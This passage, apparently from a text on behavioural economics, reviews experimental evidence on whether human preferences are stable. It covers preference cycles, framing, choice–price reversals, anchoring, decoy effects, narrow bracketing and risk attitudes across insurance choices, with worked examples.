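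Two of the five experiments used people selected because they seemed prone to cycles. Without those two experiments, the proportion falls from 46 to 40 percent (31 of 77 people). In Regenwetter and colleagues' data it was only 4 of 18. The statistical method also favours models that make narrow predictions, so a specific cyclic model can score higher than a general transitive one even when both fit the data.

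Predicting who will show cycles provides better evidence. For four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used people's choices in one set of trials to predict whether their choices in another set would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The data strongly supported a cyclic model for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show violations and 5 of the 31 others, a difference that random errors would not produce.

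Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preferences from noise. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and they make more errors when two options are nearly tied. Errors should therefore tend to be slow. The researchers infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person is at least as likely to choose x within that limit as y.

This method can also handle changing rankings. On two days out of three, the adviser ranks a just above b. On the other day, she ranks b two places above a. If she decides faster when the gap is larger, her quickest choices will be for b, so the method won't lead us to conclude that she prefers a.

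The response times establish a preference cycle for participant 27 but not for participant 26. Participant 27 preferred a 41 percent chance of $400 to a 38 percent chance of $425, and the 38 percent chance of $425 to a 35 percent chance of $450, but preferred the last gamble to the first.

In a simpler analysis of two experiments, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people's majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21 percent of the possible cycles in one experiment and 15 percent in the other. In 54 and 90 percent of those violations, respectively, every choice in the cycle was faster than the person's median, which is hard to explain by errors between nearly tied options. However, the method assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If some people decide quickly because they look only at the prize, their fast choices may not reflect strong preferences.

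Any test of transitivity needs some assumption of this kind. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) makes the same point about expected utility theory, which can be tested with random choices only by restricting the form of the randomness. A common restriction is the random utility model, in which a person adds a random term to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), which also compares choices with valuations, shows that stable preferences can fit most possible group results under weak assumptions about noise and about differences between people. Stronger assumptions or richer data can make it possible to rule out stable preferences.

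A utility function with some noise describes most people's choices within one experimental task reasonably well. The evidence is weaker for everyday shopping, where high consistency scores often reflect steady spending habits. Tversky's gambles probably reveal real cycles in a substantial minority of people, but he designed them to produce cycles, so they don't show how common cycles are elsewhere. The most frequent cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found consist of several small trade-offs, such as a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance, followed by one large trade-off that reverses them all. Within a domain, comparisons between similar options therefore don't reliably predict preferences between very different ones.

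## Do preferences survive a change in how the question is put?

Tversky's participants always answered the same kind of question, a choice between two gambles. In other experiments, researchers keep the options the same but reword them, ask for a price instead of a choice, or mention an irrelevant number first, and people's answers often change.

### The disease problem

In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 people chose between two programs. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose Program A.

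Another group read the same story with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose Program C, even though C has the same result as Program A and D is the same gamble as Program B.

The two groups' choices conflict, although their options were the same. If u(n) is the utility of n survivors, both groups had to compare u(200) with ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0). Unless these are equal, the same program is better under both descriptions, whatever the shape of u.

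Each person saw only one description, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the people (72 − 22 = 50 percent) would have chosen the sure program under the first description and the gamble under the second. Salant and Rubinstein's weaker test looks at choices without the descriptions. Under that test, a ranking could fit such a person's choices only if it treated the two programs as tied.

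*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) discusses two rival explanations. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters less the farther the outcome is from that point. Suppose the value of saving n people is √n and the value of losing n people is −√n. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the sure program has a value of 14.1 and the gamble 8.2. When they are described as deaths, the sure program has a value of −20 and the gamble −16.3, so the gamble is better. Fuzzy-trace theory instead holds that people reduce the options to their gist. Saving some people sounds better than possibly saving none, but possibly losing nobody sounds better than losing some. Both theories make the preference depend on the description, so neither provides a single ranking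 of the programs.

The gain–loss framing effect has replicated well. The Many Labs project, described in BITSS's *A replication example*, repeated tests of 13 published effects in 36 labs across 11 countries, and ten replicated, including the framing effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the project's report, concludes that success depended more on which effect the labs tested than on the participants or the setting. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, object to relying on a single version of each experiment. Thousands of answers to one story about a disease give a precise estimate of the framing effect for that story, but don't show how large framing effects are in general.

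### Are the two descriptions equivalent?

The psychologist David Mandel questioned whether people read the descriptions as equivalent. They might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Program A then has 200 or more survivors and Program C has 200 or fewer, so someone can consistently prefer A to the gamble and the gamble to C. Mandel's results suggested that more precise wording removes or greatly reduces the framing effect.

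In *Exactly*, a 2013 post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested whether the framing effect depends on people reading the numbers as minimums. They repeated the experiment with the word "exactly" before the numbers, and the effect persisted.

Descriptions with the same precise numbers can still differ in what they imply. A health official may seem to recommend a program by talking about the people it will save, or to warn against it by talking about the people who will die. People who respond to such hints are using the wording as information about the options. But the disease problem gives the exact outcomes and probabilities of both programs, so it is hard to see what a hint could add.

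### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the option they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for them using pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. Each pair had a safer bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a large one.

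The table shows one pair and the responses of a student whose interview with Lichtenstein survives as a transcript. The amounts are in points, which the experimenters later exchanged for money.

| | Long shot | Safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 | 35/36 chance of winning 400 |
| Otherwise | Lose 150 | Lose 100 |
| Average payoff | 385 | 386 |
| Times the student chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
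| The student's selling prices | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

The student's choices are consistent with one another, and so are the prices. Prices alone can never form a cycle, because they are numbers. Choices alone can also avoid cycles, as when a person always takes the bet with the better chance of winning. But the student's choices and prices together form a cycle if they all express one preference. The student prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot at 550 points, prefers 550 points to 400, and values the safer bet at 400 points.

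The same answers make the student vulnerable to a money pump. A trader could sell the student the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. The student would have lost 150 points and would again own neither bet.

In the first of Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments, 173 male students made imaginary choices between paired bets, one safer and one a long shot. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. For six of the pairs, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so the reversals don't seem to come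 from indifference.

In the second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. Reversals were less common than with selling prices, because buyers named lower prices and did not greatly overvalue the long shots. Still, 46 of 66 students made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. Reversals with buying prices are also weaker evidence against utility theory. Someone who buys a bet ends up with its outcome minus the price, so a suitably curved utility function can allow some reversals, though it can't allow them with selling prices.

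The third experiment used real bets, careful instructions and only 14 students. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. A roulette wheel then set an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet. Otherwise the student played it. A student's best strategy was therefore to name a bet's true worth. Six students still reversed every time they chose the safer bet, and another five did so sometimes.

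The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of the students out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

### Why prices favour long shots

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the prize and lowering it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. Choosing between two bets has no such obvious starting point. Someone who closes 85 percent of the gap between the prize and the average payoff would price the long shot in the table at 567 points and the safer bet at 388. Adjusting too little hardly affects the safer bet's price because its prize is already close to its average payoff.

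The 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment support this explanation. The larger the long shot's possible loss compared with the safer bet's, the more people chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes was correlated with how many people priced the long shot higher (0.55), but not with how many chose the safer bet (−0.03). One student said in an interview that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the number of points when naming a price.

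### Could errors explain reversals?

Perhaps people have the same ranking in both tasks but make errors. As with repeated choices between gambles, error rates below one half can shrink a majority but not reverse it. In all three experiments, though, most choices favoured the safer bet and most prices favoured the long shot:

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
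| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 12% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 53% | 39% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 57% | 30% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the idea that errors alone explain the reversals. The majorities among choices were small, so they might have arisen by chance from an even split in true preferences, but then the two kinds of reversal would have been equally common. In the first experiment, people chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5 percent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent.

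Their test assumes that a pricing error is equally likely whichever bet the person prefers, which may be wrong. The long shot in the table has a prize of 1,600 points, so there is much more room to overprice it than the safer bet. Someone who picked each price at random between zero and that bet's prize would price the long shot higher seven times out of eight, whatever their true preference. Errors of this kind produce many reversals in one direction and few in the other. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining random choice with the effect of the task. Random error is a less convincing explanation for someone like the student above, who made the same choice three times and whose lowest price for the long shot was higher than his highest price for the safer bet.

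### Attempts to remove the effect

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that reversals were a product of the experiments. They considered explanations such as weak incentives, confusion and the experimenters being psychologists. But the reversals persisted when they changed the procedure. Among people who chose the safer bet, a larger share priced the long shot higher when the payoffs were real than when they were imaginary.

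That doesn't necessarily mean that incentives made people less consistent. Suppose 50 people choose the safer bet and 30 of them reverse, a share of 60 percent. If real stakes lead 10 of the 20 consistent people to choose the long shot instead, the share rises to 75 percent (30 out of 40) without a single extra reversal. Grether and Plott's result is better evidence that incentives don't remove the effect than that they strengthen it. (Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals in 1996 by having people trade in repeated markets.)

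### Cycles or wrong prices?

A reversal might come from a real cycle in a person's preferences or from a mismatch between pricing and choosing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two in 1990 by adding a sure amount of money that lay between the person's two prices. For the student in the table, it could have been 475 points. They then looked at whether people chose the sure amount or each of the bets. Since everyone in this analysis had chosen the safer bet over the long shot, there were four possibilities:

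| Long shot or sure amount? | Safer bet or sure amount? | What it implies | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Sure amount | A cycle in choices | 10% |
| Sure amount | Sure amount | The long shot's price is too high | 66% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | The safer bet's price is too low | 6% |
| Sure amount | Safer bet | Both prices are wrong | 18% |

In the most common pattern, the person prices the long shot at 550 points but would rather have 475 points than play it. All three choices fit one ranking, with the sure amount first, the safer bet second and the long shot last, but the price conflicts with that ranking.

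Most reversals are therefore conflicts between two ways of asking about the same options, and only about one in ten includes a cycle within choices. These shares are approximate because errors in individual choices can both create and hide cycles. Calling a price "too high" treats choices as the standard. The data show only that the price and the choice disagree, so someone who trusted prices more could say that the choice was wrong.

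Earlier experiments were also open to the objection that the usual procedure for eliciting prices may not reward honest answers if people violate expected utility theory. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by using people's prices only to see which option they had priced higher, and sometimes letting them play that option. People therefore only had to put the prices in the right order, and the reversals still appeared.

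### Coherent arbitrariness

Prices can also be unreliable even when they rank goods sensibly. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

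The digits are unrelated to a keyboard's value, but the fifth of students with the highest digits were willing to pay $56 for it on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. This is an example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts later answers towards it. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than an ordinary one.

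One possible explanation is that students didn't know what the products were like. The next experiment therefore used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which 132 participants heard for 30 seconds before naming any prices. The experimenters then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound, three times each.

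People with the 50-cent anchor asked for an average of 60 cents, and those with the 10-cent anchor asked for 40. Repeating the sounds didn't bring the groups closer together. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and their prices rose with duration in about the same proportions. Across all participants, the average price was 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute.

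Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If they are first asked whether they would buy the ordinary wine for $25, either answer fits their range. But once they say yes, they have to value the rare wine at more than $25, and their later prices have to be consistent with that answer too.

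Two further experiments support this account. In one, people heard sounds of 100, 300 and 600 seconds in increasing or decreasing order. For the 300-second sound, those who started with the shortest asked for $5.56, and those who started with the longest asked for $3.65. Each group had adjusted its price in the right direction from its first answer.

In the other experiment, each person priced three different but equally unpleasant sounds. One group saw anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, and another saw them in reverse order. By the third sound, everyone had seen all three anchors, but their first answers still influenced their prices. The group that had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and the group that had started with 10 cents asked for 45, even though the latest anchors should have pushed their prices the other way.

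A market didn't remove the effect either. When groups of six to eight people bid in an auction to be paid to listen, bids within each group became more alike over nine rounds. But bids in groups with a high anchor didn't converge with bids in groups with a low one. Other people's bids carried little independent information, since everyone in the group had seen the same anchor.

### What the anchor shifts

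In this failure, the anchor changes only the rate at which people trade annoyance for money. In the experiment with 10-cent and 50-cent anchors, the higher anchor raised prices by about half without noticeably changing their ratios, much as a change of unit would. The anchor also doesn't seem to affect how unpleasant people find the sound. When Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank it among annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test, its place didn't depend on their social security numbers. People also still preferred more money to less.

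A shifted rate still produces a conflict if money is one of the options. Someone who would ask for 40 cents after a low anchor and 60 cents after a high one would accept an offer of 50 cents in the first case and refuse it in the second. As in the disease problem, the evidence for this conflict comes from differences between similar groups, because each person started from only one anchor.

Tests of consistency such as GARP can't detect that a person's first answer was arbitrary, because anyone who makes every later answer agree with it will pass them all. People can therefore score high in budget experiments even if their preferences formed during the experiment. Fitting a utility function to their choices doesn't show that they would have had the same function after a different first question.

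### Later anchoring experiments

Replications of anchoring effects have given mixed results. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares its first experiment, on 116 students, with three earlier ones. Bergman and colleagues found significant effects for five of six products in Sweden in 2010. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no significant effect for any of six products in 2012. The table shows the ratio of what the fifth of people with the highest anchors would pay to what the fifth with the lowest would pay, so 1 means no difference.

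| Product | Ariely and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Fudenberg and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art or design book | 2.34 | 2.68 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Keyboard | 3.46 | – | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Chocolates | 2.16 | 2.11 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Mouse or trackball | 3.03 | – | 0.77 | 1.50 |

Yoon and colleagues tried to explain the differences by varying the procedure. Fudenberg and colleagues had used computer-generated random numbers instead of social security numbers, and had recruited people for a laboratory session instead of running the experiment in class. Yoon and colleagues found that the effect was about the same whether the numbers came from social security numbers or a deck of cards, and whether the experiment took place in class or in the laboratory. Telling students that they were in an experiment rather than a class activity made no clear difference either.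 In a further experiment with 216 students, anchoring persisted even when each product had its own random number.

An anchor's effect does seem to depend on where it falls in the range of plausible prices. For someone who would pay at most $20, anchors of $25 and $50 are both too high to be tempting. This fits the idea that an anchor works by settling cases that a person's own range of prices leaves open. It also limits how arbitrary prices can be, since an anchor can't easily push them outside that range.

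The experiments with unpleasant sounds have replicated less well than those with products. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to replicate the effect of an anchor on the payment people required to listen to the sounds. Field experiments with real payments have also found weak effects or none.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of whether seeing a number first, called an anchor, changes how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early studies, and financial incentives made no clear difference to it. Random anchors had weaker effects than anchors that could carry information, such as a price another person had paid. Responding to informative anchors can be sensible, so the effect of random anchors is the better measure of how arbitrary valuations are.

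The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* analyses 2,601 effect sizes from research on many kinds of judgment and finds that high and low anchors move answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. This average is large, but the results vary widely, and a number that people merely happen to see has little or no effect.

Even a moderate effect is a problem for an analyst who wants to join two domains by pricing everything in dollars. If a person prices leave after hearing a high number and a shorter commute after hearing a low one, each set of prices can be orderly even though the exchange rate between leave and commuting time depends partly on the numbers the person heard. The analyst could check that rate without relying on either set of prices by asking the person to choose directly between more leave and a shorter commute.

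## Do preferences survive a change of menu or domain?

A direct choice between a job with more leave and one with a shorter commute avoids the problem of anchored prices. But a person might choose differently if a third job were on offer, or if they had to make another decision at the same time. The risks they take with their pension may also be weak predictors of the insurance they buy.

### Decoys

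Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products within each of six categories, including cars and beers. Each product was described by two numbers. For beer, students chose between a six-pack at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 and another at $2.60 with a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The first beer dominates this decoy, meaning that it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. The second beer doesn't, because it costs more than the decoy.

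Students chose decoys only about 2 percent of the time, but adding a decoy tended to raise the share of the option that dominated it (the attraction effect). The table shows each option's share without a decoy and with each of two decoys that it dominated.

| Option | No decoy | One decoy | Another decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 44% | 66% | 52% |
| Car B | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| Beer A | 43% | 63% | 35% |
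| Beer B | 57% | 75% | 67% |

Across all six products, the share rose in 18 of 24 cases, and the average change was 9 percentage points. At most 40 students saw each set with a decoy, so the individual figures are rough.

The effect was weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They chose the dominating options 56 percent of the time with decoys and 53 percent without. In 69 cases, a student switched from the dominating option to its competitor when the decoy was gone. In 40 cases, a student switched the other way. Ordinary inconsistency would produce both kinds of switch equally often, so the decoys account for about 29 extra switches in 552 choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

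### Why a fixed ranking can't explain the effect

Someone with a fixed ranking who chooses car A from three cars ranks it above the other two, so they would also choose it over either one alone. Adding a third car to a menu of two can therefore take customers away from car A but can't bring it new ones. Regularity is the general condition that the probability of choosing an option never rises when the menu grows.

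Random errors don't change this if they are independent of the menu. In the random utility model, a person chooses the car with the highest total of utility plus a random term. Whenever car A has the highest total of three cars, it also has a higher total than car B alone. A therefore can't be more likely to be chosen from the three than from the pair, whatever the distribution of the random terms. As *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes, this rules out the attraction effect. The same reasoning applies to a person whose ranking changes from day to day.

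The decoys' effect is hard to explain as a reduction in errors, because fewer errors should always favour the better car, yet each car gained from its own decoys. If the groups of students were alike, at least 22 percent of them (66 − 44) would have chosen car A with the first decoy present and car B without it. Each would violate axiom α, as Erna did with the apple.

A person can show the effect even if their ranking on each attribute stays the same, because combining those rankings can give different results in different menus. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves this for a model in which people combine several attribute rankings. Suppose someone picks the beer with the lowest weighted average rank, where 1 is best, quality has a weight of 0.6 and price has a weight of 0.4. The $1.80 beer averages 1.6 and the better-quality $2.60 beer averages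 1.4, so they pick the $2.60 beer. Now add a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 40. The $2.60 beer drops from second to third on price, which raises its average to 1.8, while the $1.80 beer stays at 1.6, so they pick the $1.80 beer instead.

### The middle option

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found a similar attraction effect among 372 students. When the choice was between a $1.90 beer and a better one at $2.80, 31 percent chose the cheaper beer. Its share was 43 percent with a decoy that it dominated and 19 percent with a decoy that the better beer dominated.

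Simonson also predicted and found a compromise effect, in which an option gains from being in the middle. Students chose between a television at $299 with a picture rating of 80, one at $350 with a rating of 85, and a third that was either much better or much cheaper:

| Third television | Chose $299 | Chose $350 | Chose the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $503, rating 100 | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| $146, rating 65 | 48% | 43% | 9% |

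These shares don't violate regularity, because the third television replaces another instead of adding to the menu. Fixed rankings could produce the shares, but the rankings would have to be strange. The $299 television gained 25 points when the $503 one was replaced, so nearly all of the 26 percent who wanted the most expensive television would have to prefer the cheapest of the three to the one in the middle.

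Simonson's experiment with apartments is harder to reconcile with fixed rankings. Students split evenly between an apartment 6 miles away in fair condition and another 11 miles away in better condition. When Simonson also described an apartment 1 mile away in worse condition, but told students they couldn't have it, 66 percent chose the one 6 miles away, even though the available options were the same. Some students may have taken the unavailable apartment as a sign that others valued a short journey, in which case the description gave them new information.

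On average, an option's share was 17.5 points higher when it was the compromise, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases. Simonson proposed that this happens because people who are torn between options choose the one they can most easily justify. To test this, he told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices. This strengthened the attraction effect by 17 points on average but barely changed the compromise effect.

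### Decoys outside the questionnaire

Most experiments on decoys describe every option with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested whether the effect depends on this. In three experiments, they gave some people numbers and showed others a picture, either of a wheel with part of it shaded to represent the chance of winning or of a television's image quality. The table shows the dominating option's share without and with the decoy. (The television almost dominated its decoy, which was $11 cheaper but had a much worse picture.)

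| Choice | Numbers | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles with prizes of about $200 and $500 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles with prizes of $12 and $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The drop in the last row was not quite statistically significant, and an online replication with about 4,000 people found no clear change with pictures.

Frederick and colleagues also ran 27 studies, including attempts to repeat earlier findings, with options that people could see, taste or recognize. They found no significant attraction effect in any of them. One decoy had the reverse effect. Adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice of bottled waters lowered the share of another spring water from 70 to 52 percent, perhaps because a bad option puts people off similar ones.

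Some of these decoys were not clearly dominated. A store's own orange juice, for instance, was 20 cents cheaper than the branded juice it was meant to help, and 13 percent of people chose it. But other researchers have also had difficulty producing the attraction effect. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts, only 11 of which succeeded reliably. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett looked for the effect in choices among films in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (2020). Trendl's thesis, *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics* (2019), concludes from the two film experiments that the effect doesn't extend to real-world choices.

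A very small effect may still exist in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They inferred which wines were available to each shopper from what other customers bought in the same store that day. They then studied 20 pairs of popular wines, each with one cheaper wine and one better-rated wine. When one of the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines in the store, preference shifted towards it by about 1 percent. Stores that stock different wines may also have different customers, and purchase records alone can't fully separate the two influences. The comparison also covers only people who bought one of the two wines, so it doesn't directly test regularity.

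Decoys therefore matter most to an analyst who learns preferences from questionnaires full of numbers, where adding an option that nobody wants can change the estimated trade-off between two attributes.

### Two decisions at once

Separate decisions can also conflict because their results add up. In the 1981 article that introduced the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two decisions together:

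- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

In the first decision, 84 percent took the sure gain. In the second, 87 percent took the gamble. Neither choice is unreasonable alone, and 73 percent of people made both. But together they are worse than the two options that those people rejected:

| Combination | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
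|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and second gamble | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| First gamble and sure loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The second combination pays $10 more whether the gamble succeeds or fails, yet only 3 percent of people chose it. This is an example of narrow bracketing, making each choice separately when the choices jointly determine the outcome.

The $10 comes from putting two prices on the same gamble. The second decision offers the gamble from the first with $1,000 subtracted from both outcomes. Someone who takes the sure gain in the first decision values the gamble at less than $240. The sure loss in the second is equivalent to losing $1,000 and receiving $250 for the gamble, so someone who refuses it values the gamble at more than $250. A person who makes both choices sells the gamble for $240 and keeps an identical one that they could have exchanged for $250.

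The same trick works on everyone except people with constant absolute risk aversion. If every outcome of a gamble rises or falls by the same amount, their price for it changes by exactly that amount. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that every other narrow bracketer will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of decisions.

With constant absolute risk aversion, the utility of an amount x is −e^(−ax), where a is positive. The expected utility of two independent gambles X and Y together is then −E[e^(−aX)]·E[e^(−aY)], so choosing the best gamble in each decision also gives the best combination. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* shows more generally that an observer can't tell whether a person is bracketing narrowly if and only if the value of any combination is the sum of the values of its parts, in which case narrow bracketing also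 does no harm.

When Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with real money, 28 percent of participants chose the dominated combination. The proportion was higher in a representative survey with large imaginary stakes. Their statistical model fits the survey answers best if it assumes that about 83 percent of people bracket narrowly. When Rabin and Weizsäcker presented the combined outcomes instead of the separate decisions, the dominated choices disappeared in the laboratory and became much rarer in the survey. Most people who choose the dominated combination evidently do so only because they don't add up the outcomes.

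A person can fail to take all the consequences into account without treating each decision entirely separately, so Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested for both narrow and broad bracketing in experiments on risk, giving and shopping. Suppose a person has 10 tokens to spend in each of two markets. Both markets sell heads claims, which pay $1 if a coin lands heads, and tails claims, which pay $1 if the same coin lands tails. In the first market, both claims cost one token. In the second, heads claims cost one token and tails claims cost two. A cautious narrow bracketer buys equal numbers of each claim in both markets and ends up with $8.33 whichever way the coin lands. A cautious broad bracketer buys only tails claims in the first market and only heads claims in the second, and gets $10 for certain.

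Depending on the experiment, 40–43 percent of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16 percent with broad bracketing. These tests left many participants unclassified. After adjusting for how precise each model's predictions are, the 2024 version of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* classifies 74 percent of participants as closest to narrow bracketing, 13 percent as closest to broad bracketing and 6 percent as in between.

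A narrow bracketer may have coherent preferences in each domain, and even the same utility function in all of them. Combining the domains can still go wrong, because the analyst has to decide whether that function applies to each separate result or to their total.

### Risk in insurance and pensions

Outside the laboratory, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, tested whether households are equally risk-averse when insuring their cars and their homes. Each household had chosen its deductibles, the amounts it pays itself when it makes a claim. Lower deductibles come with higher premiums, so these choices show how much a household will pay to avoid risk. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that each household has the same level of risk aversion for both kinds of insurance. Many households were more cautious when insuring their homes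 than when insuring their cars.

This result depends on households knowing how likely they are to make a claim. Suppose a household can pay $30 a year to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. If it has a 4 percent chance of making a claim, the lower deductible saves it $20 a year on average, so a household that pays $30 seems risk-averse. But it might instead think the chance is 6 percent. Households that overestimate the danger to their homes would look more cautious about homes than about cars, even if their attitude to risk were the same for both. The same problem arises in Savage's small worlds, where choices can fit the wrong combination of utilities and probabilities.

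In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues studied how employees of the aluminium company Alcoa chose five kinds of insurance, including health and disability cover, and invested their retirement savings. Using a simple model of these choices, they estimate that at most about 30 percent of employees made choices consistent with one level of risk aversion in all six domains.

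People's ranking by caution can be more stable across domains than their levels of caution. If everyone is more cautious about homes than about cars, no household has a single risk attitude, but the most cautious car owners may still be the most cautious homeowners. Einav and colleagues found a substantial common component in how employees ranked across the five insurance choices. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice better than detailed demographics or past claims did, but insurance choices were much less useful for predicting how the employee invested.

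The size of the stakes may explain some of the difference. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with their limits in two kinds of liability insurance, where much more money is at stake. Households' ranking by caution was stable across choices with similar stakes but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this.

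Even without a common scale, a stable ordering of people lets a statistician predict that someone who buys generous health cover will probably buy more disability cover than their colleagues. It doesn't tell an adviser how much cover to recommend. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, instead assume that a household's preferences are the same in three lines of insurance and use this to narrow the range of preferences that fit its choices. The assumption makes the estimates more precise, but that precision is misleading if the assumption is false.

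### Small bets and large ones

Caution about small bets can conflict with ordinary behaviour towards large ones. Suppose a person would turn down, at any level of wealth, a coin toss that loses them $100 or wins them $110. Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Theorem* (2000) that if this person maximizes the expected utility of their wealth, their seemingly mild caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

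Let u(w) be the person's utility when their total wealth is w, and assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Turning down the toss means that winning would add no more utility than losing would remove:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Write u′ for the utility of one more dollar. Since u′ falls as wealth rises, the left side is at least 110 × u′(w + 110), and the right side is at most 100 × u′(w − 100). Therefore

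u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 100).

So a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value to the person each time they become $210 richer. These reductions compound because the person would turn down the toss at every level of wealth.

Suppose the next dollar is worth one unit of utility. The first $210 of a prize adds at most 210 units, the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. However large the prize, the total can't exceed 210 × 11 = 2,310 units. For losses, the value of a dollar rises by at least 10 percent with every $210 lost. Losing $1,680, or eight steps of $210, therefore removes at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,401 units. The person must therefore turn down a coin toss between losing $1,680 and winning a trillion dollars. With a tighter calculation, Rabin reduces the loss to $1,000.

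Nobody can observe how a person would choose at every level of wealth, but the argument produces strange results even over a narrower range. If the person would turn down the small toss at every wealth level within a $10,000 range, an extra dollar at the top of that range is worth less than 1.2 percent of what it is worth at the bottom.

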